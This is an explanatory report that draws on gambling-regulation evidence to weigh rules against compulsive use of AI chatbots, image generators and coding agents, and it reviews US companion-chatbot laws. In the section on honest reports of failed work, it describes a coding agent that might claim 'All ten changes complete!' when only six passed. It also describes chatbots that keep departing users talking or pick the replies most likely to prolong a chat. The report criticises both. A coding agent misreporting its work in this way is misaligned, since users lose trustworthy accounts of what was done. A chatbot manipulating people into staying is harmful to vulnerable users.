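Slots have kept growing under the 2025 stake limits. According to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026), companies' slots revenue, which is roughly what players lost, was £773 million in the first three months of 2026, up 12% from the same months of 2025. Spins rose 7%. The average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, but the number of sessions rose 18%, partly because some companies changed how they measure them. The average loss per active account, which doesn't depend on how sessions are measured, rose by about 6%.

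Players lost an average of about 3p per spin. At a return of 95%, this implies a typical stake of roughly 60p, so a £5 limit can affect only a small minority of spins. Those spins may be the most harmful, and losses might have grown faster without the limit. In *Evaluation update*, Sutcliffe (2026) promised an independent report on the stake limits and several other policies by the end of 2026.

British gamblers show little sign of having moved to other products. The Commission's 2023 assessment found no sizeable rise in revenue from other kinds of gambling, although it could not measure illegal gambling well. Tupikova (2026) reports in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* that online casino revenue rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the first year of the stake limits, while online betting revenue fell 6.6%. Betting revenue should have grown if the limits had driven slots players to sports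 betting.

### Looser rules in Australia's Northern Territory

Stevens and Livingstone (2019), in *Evaluating changes in electronic gambling machine policy on user losses*, studied the Northern Territory, where the government loosened its rules on gambling machines. Until May 2013, gamblers in pubs and clubs had to use $1 coins and could load at most $250 into a machine. After that, they could use banknotes and load up to $1,000. In 2015, the government also raised the maximum number of machines from 10 to 20 in a pub and from 45 to 55 in a club.

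Inflation-adjusted losses in pubs and clubs had been flat since 2010, but then rose by 19%, 9%, 8% and 5% in successive years, a total of 47%. In the territory's two casinos, where machines had always taken banknotes, losses fell by 13% over the same period.

Including casinos makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a general rise in enthusiasm for gambling machines should have raised losses there too. However, some gamblers may have switched from casinos to pubs, which would make the effect look larger than it was. The 19% rise came before venues added any machines under the new caps, so banknotes are the more likely cause of that part of the increase, although the two earlier studies of limits on banknotes had mixed results.

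Stevens and Livingstone also report that indoor smoking bans reduced losses on Australian machines by 5% to 10%, perhaps because smokers had to take breaks outside. This fits *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review of 86 studies in which McAuliffe, Edson and colleagues (2021) thought breaks during a session showed promise. However, they found no unambiguous evidence that any measure works, and warned that many of the published results might not replicate. Of the 55 newer studies that Riley and colleagues reviewed, four tested forced breaks and only one tested speed.

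### Norway's removal of slot machines

Norway went much further than Britain. In 2001, it had about 19,000 slot machines, many of them in shopping centres, grocery stores and bus stations. The government banned banknotes in the machines in July 2006 and removed the machines a year later. From 2009, the state-owned gambling company installed about a fifth as many terminals, which require a personal card and enforce a maximum loss.

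*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) used telephone surveys of 28,251 people to estimate what share of the population had taken part in each kind of gambling during the previous year.

| Kind of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or the new terminals | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
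| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino games, bingo and scratch cards | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |

Between the first two periods, machine gambling fell by 17.2 percentage points, while the three possible substitutes grew by a total of 2.1 points. Even if every additional player had been a former machine gambler, only about one in eight people who quit the machines would have taken up a substitute. Online games grew much more after 2014, when the state company began to offer them.

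But these figures are counts of people, not of money or hours, and the heaviest gamblers may have behaved differently. *Changes in Norwegian gambling habits*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes interviews in 2009 with 22 former machine players who had gambling problems. Five had stopped before the ban and nine stopped or cut down sharply because of it. The other eight gambled as much as before or more, on online slots, bingo machines, poker or bingo.

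Evidence on whether Norway's ban on gambling machines reduced harm is mixed. Calls to the country's gambling helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 machine gamblers and found that their gambling problems decreased after the ban, with no sign that the gamblers had switched to other games, but its second survey took place only about four months after the ban. SINTEF's population surveys put the rate of gambling problems at 0.7% before the ban and 0.8% a year after it, but they could have detected a change only if the rate had at least halved or doubled.

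Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems* argues that gamblers quickly turned to sports betting and online games after the ban. It describes gamblers in treatment, who still had a problem, so it may not reflect what happened to most former players. The ban probably reduced harm overall, but many of those with the worst problems found something else to play. People with a compulsive attachment to one chatbot could switch to another even more easily, so a rule that covered only one kind of app might do little for them.

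### A minimum delay

A 2.5-second minimum would make no difference to an image generator that already takes 15 seconds per set. A delay long enough to matter would slow useful work. If an illustrator needs 50 pictures and accepts 30% of those generated, an extra 45 seconds per attempt would add about two hours to the job.

Delays make more sense for companion chatbots, where the user has no job to finish. In Chai's tests, a two-second delay shortened conversations by 6%. But people in the roulette experiment spent more time on the slower game, so a company or regulator should test how a delay affects users' sleep and total hours of use before adopting one.

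The ban on slam stops should not apply to AI. A slam stop gives slot machine players a false sense of control, but stopping a bad chatbot reply halfway saves the user time and sometimes money.

### Autoplay and coding agents

A literal autoplay ban would defeat the purpose of coding agents, which is to work unattended. If an agent took 200 steps and each took ten seconds to approve, the user would spend about 33 minutes clicking and could not leave the desk. The ban might therefore keep some people at the screen for longer.

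The Gambling Commission banned autoplay partly because some players lost track of their gambling or found it hard to stop. An AI product could deal with the same problem by asking the user to approve a budget, such as $5 or one hour, before each run. The agent would work freely within the budget, then save its work and stop. The drawback is that it might stop overnight, while the user is asleep and the job is nearly done.

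Britain's rule against automatically buying more poker chips would be easier to apply to AI. AI companies could stop refilling credits automatically and ask users to confirm each purchase. This would take most users a few seconds, and the Northern Territory's experience with banknotes suggests that small obstacles to payment can matter. Businesses that run AI services for their own customers would need an exemption, since missing a confirmation request could shut their service down.

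Any such rule would need to account for workarounds. After the British autoplay ban, a few gamblers who complained to the Commission pointed out that they could use auto-clickers, programs that press the button for them. Many users of coding agents could write a similar program in minutes.

### Honest reports of failed work

The ban on celebrating disguised losses works because a computer can compare the payout with the stake. AI products usually have no similar check, since only the user can say whether a story or picture is good. But some results of coding agents can often be checked automatically, such as whether the tests ran and how many passed.

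Suppose an agent attempts ten changes, of which six pass their tests, two fail and two go untested. A message saying "All ten changes complete!" would resemble a loss disguised as a win. Under the British approach, the message would give the numbers plainly and keep ticks, congratulations and other signs of success for the six that passed. Ordinary software should produce this summary from the test records, because a language model might misreport them.

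This rule would cost little and would help users who have no trouble stopping. It would not catch code that passes its tests but is hard to maintain, which was one of Thomas's complaints about vibe coding. It would also do nothing for image generators unless they could check something specific, such as whether the words on a poster match the prompt.

### A cap on the price of one try

A cap on stakes limits a gambler's average loss per spin, but paying more per attempt with an AI agent can lower the average cost of a success. Suppose one agent charges $2 per run and succeeds 80% of the time, while another charges $0.50 and succeeds 10% of the time. A success costs $2.50 on average with the first and $5 with the second. A cap of $1 per run would push the user towards the second agent and raise the average number of attempts per success from 1.25 to 10.

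A cap on the price of each purchase would suit companion apps that sell loot boxes, and it could be lower for young adults, like Britain's stake limit for online slots. Other products would do better to show the maximum price before each run, so that an agent cannot spend more than the user expects. Neither measure limits how many attempts people make.

### Showing the hit rate

An AI company would have to estimate its hit rate from what users do. A random sample of 800 outputs would be enough to estimate a 25% hit rate to within about three percentage points. Deciding what counts as a success is harder. Downloads are an imperfect measure, and a company could choose whichever measure makes its product look best, so a regulator would have to define the measure for each type of product.

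An average would also mislead people with unusually hard prompts. The prediction program in *Naïve PAINE* suggests that image generators could give a separate estimate for each prompt.

Many gamblers misunderstand return to player, so a percentage alone may not help users much. If a service charges $0.20 per clip and a quarter of its clips are acceptable, it could tell users that about half of them succeed within three attempts and nine in ten within eight, which would cost up to $1.60. Someone on a twelfth attempt would then have good reason to rewrite the prompt or give up.

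### Letting people leave

The rule against encouraging customers to continue after they signal that they want to stop fits companion chatbots best. A chatbot that answers a goodbye by promising "one more thing" acts much like a casino that offers a departing player a free game. A regulator could check compliance by repeating the test that De Freitas and colleagues ran on companion apps.

Users would lose almost nothing under the rule. It would need exceptions for messages that serve the user, such as a warning about unsaved work or an offer of help to someone who has mentioned suicide. It would not cover engagement tuning that makes conversations more absorbing before the user says goodbye.

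Britain bans specific features, such as turbo buttons, that inspectors can look for in a game. A chatbot's manipulative replies can emerge from training, so regulators would need to test how it behaves and repeat the tests after each update.

### Making good results more certain

A gambling company has no reason to make wins certain. A machine with a 92% return and no randomness would take $1 and give back 92 cents on every play. An AI user wants a usable result, so an AI company can improve its product by reducing uncertainty.

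One way is to make sampling less random. In the earlier example, halving the temperature raised the probability of the likelier token from 80% to 94%. This raises the hit rate if that token leads to the right answer, but if the other token does, the hit rate falls from 20% to 6% and regenerating is less likely to help. Lower randomness therefore suits tasks the model usually gets right, such as copying figures from invoices into a table. It would make stories and pictures more repetitive. It would not stop people from continually rewriting a prompt, since even a small change in wording can produce a different result.

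A company can also generate several drafts and show the user only the best. If each draft has a 30% chance of being acceptable, four independent drafts have a 76% chance of including at least one that is. With a program that always recognises an acceptable draft, the user would need 1.3 attempts on average instead of 3.3. The company would generate 5.3 drafts instead of 3.3, so its computing costs would rise by more than half. This works better for code, which the company can test, than for pictures, because people disagree about which ones are good.

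Generating several outputs and showing the user only the best one doesn't always make a product less like a slot machine. If each output has a 10% chance of success, picking the best of four raises the user's chance of success per attempt to 34%, which makes the outcome of each attempt more uncertain. The effect also depends on how the program chooses. Chai showed users whichever of four replies was most likely to keep them talking, and conversations got longer.

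If a company refunds failures, the user still can't be sure of getting a good result but doesn't pay for the bad ones. Companies can easily refund attempts that produce an error or a blank picture. Refunding every output the user dislikes is much more expensive. Suppose a clip costs the user $0.20 and the company $0.08, and a quarter of clips are acceptable. The company spends an average of $0.32 per acceptable clip, so with full refunds it would have to charge at least that much to avoid a loss. A user who accepted only one clip in 20 would cost it $1.60 per accepted clip. The company could limit this expense by refunding only a fixed number of failures per accepted clip.

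Charging only for accepted results costs the user the same as refunding every failure, but the user doesn't have to pay first and claim the money back, which some people would forget to do. Charging this way works best when both sides can agree in advance on what counts as success, such as code that passes tests the customer supplied. It makes little sense for a companion chatbot, which has no finished result to accept.

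Refunds and charging per result also make failed attempts free, so people no longer have a financial reason to stop. An illustrator with a deadline would probably welcome that, but someone who already stays up too late generating pictures for fun might stay up later unless the company limited attempts.

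## Limits, reminders, self-exclusion and monitoring

Gambling companies also offer tools for individual customers, such as spending limits, warning messages and bans that people can request on themselves. Riley and colleagues reviewed both tools that gamblers must sign up for and tools that apply to everyone. People who sign up may already want to gamble less, so comparing them with other gamblers can make a tool look more effective than it is.

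### Self-exclusion

Self-exclusion lets a person ask a gambling company to refuse them service for a set period. A scheme may cover a single website or venue, or many. The review included twelve studies of self-exclusion, more than of any other tool. Several found that people gambled less or had fewer symptoms of a gambling problem afterwards.

However, people often breach self-exclusion. In a scheme covering many venues, about a third of participants gambled at a venue they had asked to ban them. People seemed to comply mainly because they feared embarrassment, so a ban may be weaker online, where nobody would see them try to get in. In another study, many people banned from casinos went to casinos in neighbouring jurisdictions instead.

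Short bans may not be enough for the heaviest gamblers. In a randomised trial, a seven-day ban from gambling websites reduced cravings but didn't change how much people gambled in the short term. In a study of online poker players, those who had excluded themselves were spending less time and money a year after their bans ended than similar players who had never done so. But heavier gamblers who had chosen a ban of under three months spent just as much.

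### Optional limits

Pre-commitment means setting a binding limit on time or money before starting to play. An online gambler might set a deposit limit of $200 a month, and the company would refuse deposits beyond that until the next month. Riley and colleagues found 11 studies of voluntary limits, some of which suggest that limits help the people who use them. In a study of almost 50,000 gamblers, heavy players who set a limit cut their spending more than players who did not.

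But only 1.31% of the gamblers in that study set one. Reminders help a little. When researchers sent messages about deposit limits to customers of Australian betting sites, 0.71% set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who got no message. In another trial, prompts led more people to set limits but did not reduce gambling, perhaps because some people chose limits well above what they would have spent.

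Limits work better when every customer is asked to choose whether to set one. The University of Sydney's *Voluntary betting controls are a bad gamble* (2021) describes a study of 40,000 Australian gamblers in which use of limits rose sharply when customers had to set one or opt out. But one in four of the 6,000 people who used deposit limits later loosened them.

The design of a deposit-limit tool also affects the limits people choose. In a field trial with a large British gambling company, the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, redesigned the tool, and customers chose limits almost 50% lower. The original design may have nudged people towards high amounts. In a later trial, the team tested bank messages promoting tools for managing gambling and found no statistically significant effect (*Financial institutions as harm reducers*, 2026). Many people engaged with the messages,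 but few went on to use a tool.

Optional limits also tend to apply to one company at a time, so someone with a $200 monthly limit at each of five betting sites can still deposit $1,000 a month. *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia* (Hing, Browne and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Australian scheme applies limits this way.

### Limits that cover every operator

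*Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) compared the laws of 30 European countries. Twenty-seven provided for limits in some form, but only Germany had a limit that applied across competing companies. New customers there choose a monthly deposit limit of up to €1,000, which the gambling authority records in a central file. Someone who has set the maximum and deposits €700 at one company has €300 left for all the others that month. Gamblers who can show they have enough money may apply for a higher limit. Marionneau and colleagues call for an evaluation of the German system, which would be the best guide to whether such a limit works in a competitive market.

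Norway gets a similar result by having very few legal operators. The state company Norsk Tipping controls most of the market, and Public Gaming's *Norsk Tipping lowers the loss limit for customers* reports that the company introduced a mandatory limit on total losses across all its games in 2016. Players must choose their own limit, up to 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month, and lower maximums apply to riskier games and younger players. Norsk Tipping says the average limit players set is 3,600 kroner, less than a fifth of the maximum. For many customers, the requirement to choose a limit may matter more than the legal cap.

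Few Norwegians seem to switch to other operators when they reach their limit. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* describes a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, very few of whom said they did this. The survey would have missed people who had already left for foreign sites, but few Norwegian gamblers seem to use those sites. Focus Gaming News' *Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore gambling* reports that 2.6% used unlicensed foreign companies in 2025, down from 3.8% in 2024.

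The limit's effect on harm is less clear. In surveys by the University of Bergen, the share of adults at moderate risk of gambling problems rose from 2.3% in 2015 to 3.1% in 2019, even though the limit took effect in between. Gambling problems fell by half after 2019, according to *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health. But over those years Norway tightened its loss limits, blocked more payments to foreign gambling companies and restricted advertising. Stiftelsen Dam's *De samfunnsøkonomiske besparelsene ved den norske reguleringen av pengespill* (2024), a report on the economic benefits of the country's gambling rules, concludes that the effects of these measures are difficult to separate. The Norwegian government's action plan on gambling and gaming problems, *Handlingsplan mot speleproblem 2026–2029*, cites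 more recent figures from Norsk Tipping that show some increase in problems.

The loss limit probably helps as part of this package, but it did not prevent the rise in gambling problems before 2019. The regulator, Lotteritilsynet (2026), also credits the combination of measures, including action against illegal operators, with keeping most gamblers in the legal market.

Binding limits seem to work better than ones people can ignore. Marionneau and colleagues cite a Canadian study of online gambling records, in which people who set binding limits reduced their spending more than people who set non-binding ones. However, those who chose binding limits may have been more determined to cut down. Many European countries also discourage impulsive increases by making gamblers wait between 24 hours and seven days to raise a limit, while letting them lower it at once or almost at once.

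### Pop-up messages and forced breaks

Pop-up messages interrupt play with a warning, a fact about the odds, the time spent playing, or a question such as whether the person has spent more than they can afford. Riley and colleagues found nine studies of general messages, with mixed results. In one experiment, messages slowed people's betting during losing streaks, but their average stake went up. In another, people who got warnings while winning played fewer spins, but warnings during losses made no difference, which is discouraging because people who chase losses are among those who most need to stop.

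When a message interrupts gambling, the pause may matter more than the words. Galipeau, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions*, note that in some experiments a pause alone reduced gambling as much as a pause with a message. They also warn that people pay less attention to a message they have seen many times. Messages are hard to test in real venues because researchers need the owners' cooperation. In one field study, a 15-second message shown four times an hour became a 10-second message shown once an hour at an owner's request, which cut the total interruption from 60 seconds an hour to 10.

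Galipeau and colleagues designed a trial in Quebec to get round this problem. They recruited 80 people to gamble in a laboratory that looks like a bar, led them to believe they were risking their own money, and randomly assigned half to see messages. The results were due in 2026 but do not appear to be out yet. *SAFESLOT* (di Palma, Bellezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned Italian trial that will compare uninterrupted play on a virtual slot machine with plain pauses and with pauses that include questions about craving and the chance of winning. That trial should help separate the effect of the pause from that of the questions, but it has no results yet.

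Teaching people about gambling seems to do little to change how they gamble. In *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players*, researchers gave some players a video or a quiz about mistaken beliefs. These players then gambled about as much as a control group and were no more likely to take breaks, exclude themselves or change their loss limits.

Long breaks look more promising than short ones. A 90-second break after an hour of play did not reduce gambling among 7,190 Norwegian machine players. A European gambling site imposed a 60-minute break on anyone who made ten deposits within 24 hours. Among 2,021 British customers, the share who stopped gambling rose from 0.1% to 45% on days with a break.

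*The effect of mandatory play breaks on subsequent gambling behavior* examined nearly 157,000 breaks among 21,129 online players. Players chose to stay away for disproportionately longer after a 15-minute break than after a break of five minutes or 90 seconds, but when they came back, they bet about as much as before. In a laboratory study of students, forced breaks increased cravings, and an eight-minute break increased them more than a three-minute one. A break of a few minutes may frustrate people without giving them enough time to find something else to do.

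### Personal feedback

Personal feedback gives gamblers information about their own behaviour, such as a report of what they have lost over six months. Riley and colleagues found seven studies of feedback that gamblers requested and eight of feedback they received automatically. In one study, online gamblers who saw the difference between their estimated and actual spending then gambled less than a control group. A message that very few people play 1,000 games in a row shortened sessions more than a general warning did.

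The people who most need feedback may be the least willing to receive it. In another study, users who screened positive for a gambling problem were more likely than others to leave the feedback programme and to react badly to its notifications.

*Reaching Out to Big Losers* describes a randomised trial in which Norsk Tipping contacted some of its heaviest spenders by phone or letter. Over the next year, expected losses fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% among people the company did not contact. The published graph covers only 596 of the 1,003 people in each group, those for whom the study went to plan, so the effect of trying to call everyone may be smaller. The trial is still some of the best evidence for any measure aimed at individual gamblers.

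### Finding risky play in account data

A company deciding whom to call needs to identify customers who may be in trouble. Online operators record every deposit, bet, win and loss, as well as how long people play. Software can combine these records into a risk score. Raising or removing a limit is one warning sign, and the size of the limit is also informative. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* followed 104,413 customers of Norway's horse-betting company and found that people who set higher limits in 2021 generally spent more in 2023.

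It is less clear how well these scores identify people with gambling problems. In *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2024) found only six studies that compared account data with people's own reports of gambling problems. Self-exclusion is a poor substitute for such reports. In one study that Riley and colleagues reviewed, a fifth of self-excluders had been gambling online for less than 24 hours, and some of them may have excluded themselves because they disliked the site rather than because they had a gambling problem.

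The error rate of a system that flags customers for problem gambling depends on how many customers it flags. Suppose 2,000 of a company's 100,000 customers have a serious gambling problem. If the company flags the 20,000 it rates as riskiest, at least 18,000 of them will not have such a problem, even if it finds all 2,000 who do. If it flags only 2,000 and is right about half of them, it misses 1,000 people who have a problem. A company can accept many false alarms if it only sends flagged customers a friendly message, but not if it closes their accounts.

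### What AI companies offer

By late 2026, AI companies mostly offered adults reminders they could dismiss. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced a pop-up for long sessions that reads, "is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither is clearly labelled as a way to end the session.

According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, Claude users can choose to get a reminder after a certain amount of use in a day, or set quiet hours on particular days. Someone who opens Claude during quiet hours sees a reminder that they had set the time aside for something else, and can press "Continue". Anthropic says neither control is a hard lock. Both are separate from the plan's usage limits, which the company sets and which apply whether or not the user wants to cut down.

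Teenagers face stricter controls. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version with break reminders. OpenAI applies this version automatically to anyone who says they are 13 to 17 or whose age its software estimates as under 18. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also set quiet hours during which ChatGPT does not work. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent is notified. There appears to be no equivalent lock that adults can set for themselves.

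TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that Character.AI would remind all users to take a break after an hour. In October 2025, the company announced that it would limit under-18s to two hours of chat a day, lower that limit over the following weeks and end their open-ended chats by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). Parents can also see reports of how much time their child spends on the service, according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

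The company had to work out who was under 18, and it made mistakes. PiunikaWeb (2025) described adults who could find no clear way to prove their age after being warned that they would lose access. One was an 18-year-old paying subscriber.

There appears to be no published trial of a break reminder or usage limit in a chatbot. The nearest evidence concerns smartphones. In *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use*, Sarker, Dey and Mukta (2025) surveyed 109 people and found that 19.3% were unwilling to use any app that limited their phone use, because they did not want restrictions or found such apps annoying. The researchers then spent three weeks testing a gentler app based on notifications, but they describe the result only as a proof of concept.

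Gambling research gives little reason to expect that a reminder users can dismiss in a second will have much effect. AI companies could easily test this by showing reminders to a random half of users and comparing how long people in each group stayed, how they slept and whether those who wanted to cut down did so. Character.AI's ban on teenage chats was also a chance to learn whether young people slept more, found other things to do or moved to another chatbot, but nobody seems to have published a study of this.

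### How people on Reddit tried to quit

Some people try to stop without help from the company. In 79 of the Reddit entries that Shen and colleagues analysed, people said whether something they had tried helped. These were the most common approaches.

| What people tried | Entries calling it helpful | Entries calling it unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting down or stopping, often by deleting the app or account | 13 | 15 |
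| Substitute activities | 18 | 1 |
| Making real connections with people | 4 | 3 |

Deleting an account is the closest thing most chatbots have to self-exclusion, but users can usually open another within minutes. One person repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still could not stop using it. By contrast, a gambling company that accepts a self-exclusion request has to try to keep the person out.

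The substitute activities included drawing, gaming, writing stories and roleplaying with people instead of a chatbot. One person suggested taking up hobbies that matched the characters in a roleplay, such as cooking if the characters were chefs. Unlike a reminder, these activities give people something to do when they would otherwise have opened the app.

The success rate of 18 out of 19 is encouraging but probably an overestimate. Even if these were a random sample of attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. People may also be more likely to write about a hobby that helped than one they dropped after a week, and those who managed to take up a hobby may have had milder problems to begin with. The entries do not show whether people were still avoiding chatbots months later, or whether gaming became a new problem for some of them.

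Making real connections helped all four people who had been attached to a chatbot companion and none of the three who had been immersed in roleplay. If the type of use made no difference, a split this clean would occur only about one time in 35. But the researchers compared many strategies and types of use, so a few patterns this striking are likely to appear by chance. Friends could plausibly help someone who had used a chatbot for company, and the idea deserves a proper trial.

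### Hours, privacy and switching

Monitoring would be harder to apply to AI use than to gambling. A gambler's losses are part of the harm, so a gambling company can see some of that harm in the customer's account. Hours spent with an AI product are much less informative. In the one-year follow-up by Suh and colleagues, frequency of AI use accounted for only about 19% of the variation in problematic-use scores. A company that contacted its heaviest users would bother many people who were working and miss some who used the product for only two hours a night, but at the expense of sleep they badly needed.

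A chatbot company could learn more by analysing what people write, but this would be far more intrusive than looking at a list of bets. People tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and sexual fantasies. At OpenAI, trained reviewers already assess signs of serious self-harm or disordered eating among teenagers before the company notifies a linked parent. Many adults would accept such reviews when someone's life may be in danger, but not to check whether they chat too much. If they knew a company was looking for signs of compulsive use, some might stop mentioning that they wanted to quit.

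A less intrusive approach is to compare people's behaviour with limits they set themselves. If someone sets quiet hours from eleven at night and presses "Continue" on 20 nights out of 30, the company has fairly good evidence that they are struggling to keep to their own plan, without reading any conversations or deciding how much use is too much. Some of these people will just have had a deadline, so the company should offer a stricter lock or a list of other things to try rather than impose a ban.

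Users switching to other chatbots is a harder problem. One person in the Reddit study grew frustrated with Character.AI's content filters and moved to a chatbot without them, where their use became compulsive. Others build their own chatbots from models that anyone can download. 404 Media reports that sites for doing this tend to require more technical skill, which will put some people off. But a model can run on someone's own computer without sending usage data to anybody.

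A German-style limit across all companies would therefore have large gaps. It would also require more than a billion chatbot users to prove their identity and a central body to record their use, which is a lot to ask when nobody knows how common compulsive use is. Letting people choose a limit that covers several products would be more reasonable. In a small interview study that Riley and colleagues reviewed, gamblers liked a tool that applied their budget across sites through the payment service. A phone's operating system could similarly apply one limit to every companion app.

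Within a single product, AI companies could offer adults a lock that blocks use, with a delay of at least 24 hours before they can loosen it. Someone who uses the same chatbot for work and for roleplay may need to lock only the roleplay. The lock would not affect people who did not want it, but the gambling studies suggest that very few people would find it in a settings menu. Companies would have to ask everyone whether they wanted one, perhaps when they first opened a companion character or after they had dismissed several late-night reminders.

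## What the law requires of AI products

Buying credits from an AI company is almost certainly not gambling legally, so the rules for slot machines don't apply to it. Lawmakers have begun to write separate rules on compulsive AI use. Most of these cover only chatbots, and the strictest parts usually protect only minors.

### Why AI credits are not gambling

Legal definitions of gambling differ between countries, but most require that the customer pays a stake, that chance at least partly determines the outcome, and that the customer can win a prize of value. In British law, the prize in a game of chance must be money or something worth money.

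Suppose an image service charges 20 cents a picture. The user pays, and chance affects how good the picture is, as it does with a photographer's work, but there is no prize in the usual sense because the user gets a picture every time. Even if a designer could sell an unusually good picture for $500, a court would probably treat the 20 cents as the price of a service, not a stake in a game.

An app that sells random character cards for a companion chatbot is much closer to gambling. Suppose each card costs $2 and one in 100 is rare. If users can sell rare cards to each other for money, the cards have monetary value, so the company might need a gambling licence in Britain. If the cards are locked to the buyer's account, British gambling law probably doesn't apply, although buying a card may feel much the same.

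Belgium's broader definition covers games in which chance plays any part and a stake can lead to a loss or gain of any kind, so even locked cards could count. An ordinary image generator would probably still fall outside it, because generating a picture isn't a game.

### What happened with loot boxes

In 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator concluded that paid loot boxes were illegal without a licence, and some large publishers stopped selling them there. But in 2022, the legal researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82 still made money from random items.

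The Dutch regulator applied its own interpretation of the law and fined the publisher Electronic Arts €10 million over the card packs in its football games. The country's highest administrative court overturned the fine in 2022, ruling that opening packs was part of a larger game of skill and not a separate game of chance. The maker of a companion app that sold random cards could make a similar argument if the cards were a small part of the service.

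China has required game companies to publish the odds of getting random items since 2017. Xiao and colleagues found in 2020 that 87 of 91 popular iPhone games with loot boxes published the odds somewhere, but only five showed them automatically on the purchase page. A rule that requires companies to publish odds therefore needs to specify where the odds must appear.

Several countries have written rules for loot boxes without calling them gambling. South Korea has required companies to publish the odds since March 2024. Since September 2024, Australia has rated new games with paid random items at least M, which means they are not recommended for children under 15. Brazil passed a law in 2025 that bans loot boxes in games aimed at minors.

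Published odds would help buyers of the character cards. If one card in 100 is rare, a buyer has to spend $200 on 100 cards, on average, to get a rare one, and about 37% of people who buy 100 cards will get none.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in the state. It defines these as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, as well as many video game characters and smart speakers. The law therefore largely does not cover coding agents and ordinary image generators.

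The operator must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide and self-harm. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit material.

The required reminder appears only after three hours of continuous use, so a teenager who talks to a companion from 10 p.m. to 12:30 a.m. every night would never see it. Those who do see it can dismiss it.

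The law took effect on 1 January 2026. People injured because an operator broke it can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, explains that the user would have to show a concrete harm, such as a worsened mental health condition, and that a missing notice alone would not be enough.

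New York's law requires less but doesn't depend on knowing a user's age. According to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), it requires companies to tell every user every three hours that the companion is not human, and to have a procedure for users who may harm themselves. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* reports that the state's attorney general enforces the law with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which help fund suicide prevention. Neither state limits how long people can use a chatbot.

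### The state laws of 2026

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. All but New York's and Rhode Island's also place stricter duties on companies when users are minors.

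These are the provisions closest to compulsive use in six of the laws.

| State | Products | Rule on prolonged use | Starts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | AI companions | Reminder every three hours, for all users, that the companion is not human | In force | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California | Companion chatbots | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | 1 January 2026 | Private suits, at least $1,000 per violation |
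| Oregon | AI companions | For minors, break reminders and no rewards or guilt-inducing messages to prolong use | 1 January 2027 | Private suits, at least $1,000 per violation |
| Colorado | Conversational AI services | No points or rewards to encourage minors' engagement | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general |
| Idaho | Conversational AI services | No points or similar rewards for minors at unpredictable intervals | 1 July 2027 | Attorney general |
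| Nebraska | Conversational AI services | Same as Idaho | 1 July 2027 | Attorney general, at least $1,000 per violation and at most $500,000 per operator |

The laws' definitions matter as much as the duties they impose, because they determine which products are covered. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. It might not cover a chatbot that never asks an unprompted question. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) covers any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation, which would include ChatGPT. But it exempts products designed and marketed mainly for developers or businesses, so it wouldn't cover most coding agents.

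Nebraska's cap also weakens the law against large companies. An operator with 100,000 accounts held by minors would pay at most $5 per account in fines, however many times it broke the law. The attorney general can also seek damages and a court order, and an order to remove a feature would probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

Washington's law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, targets relationships more directly. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, it restricts the use of "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors, including building romantic bonds and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Connecticut goes further. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids companies to offer minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, whereas most states require reasonable measures to prevent them.

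### Rewards at unpredictable intervals

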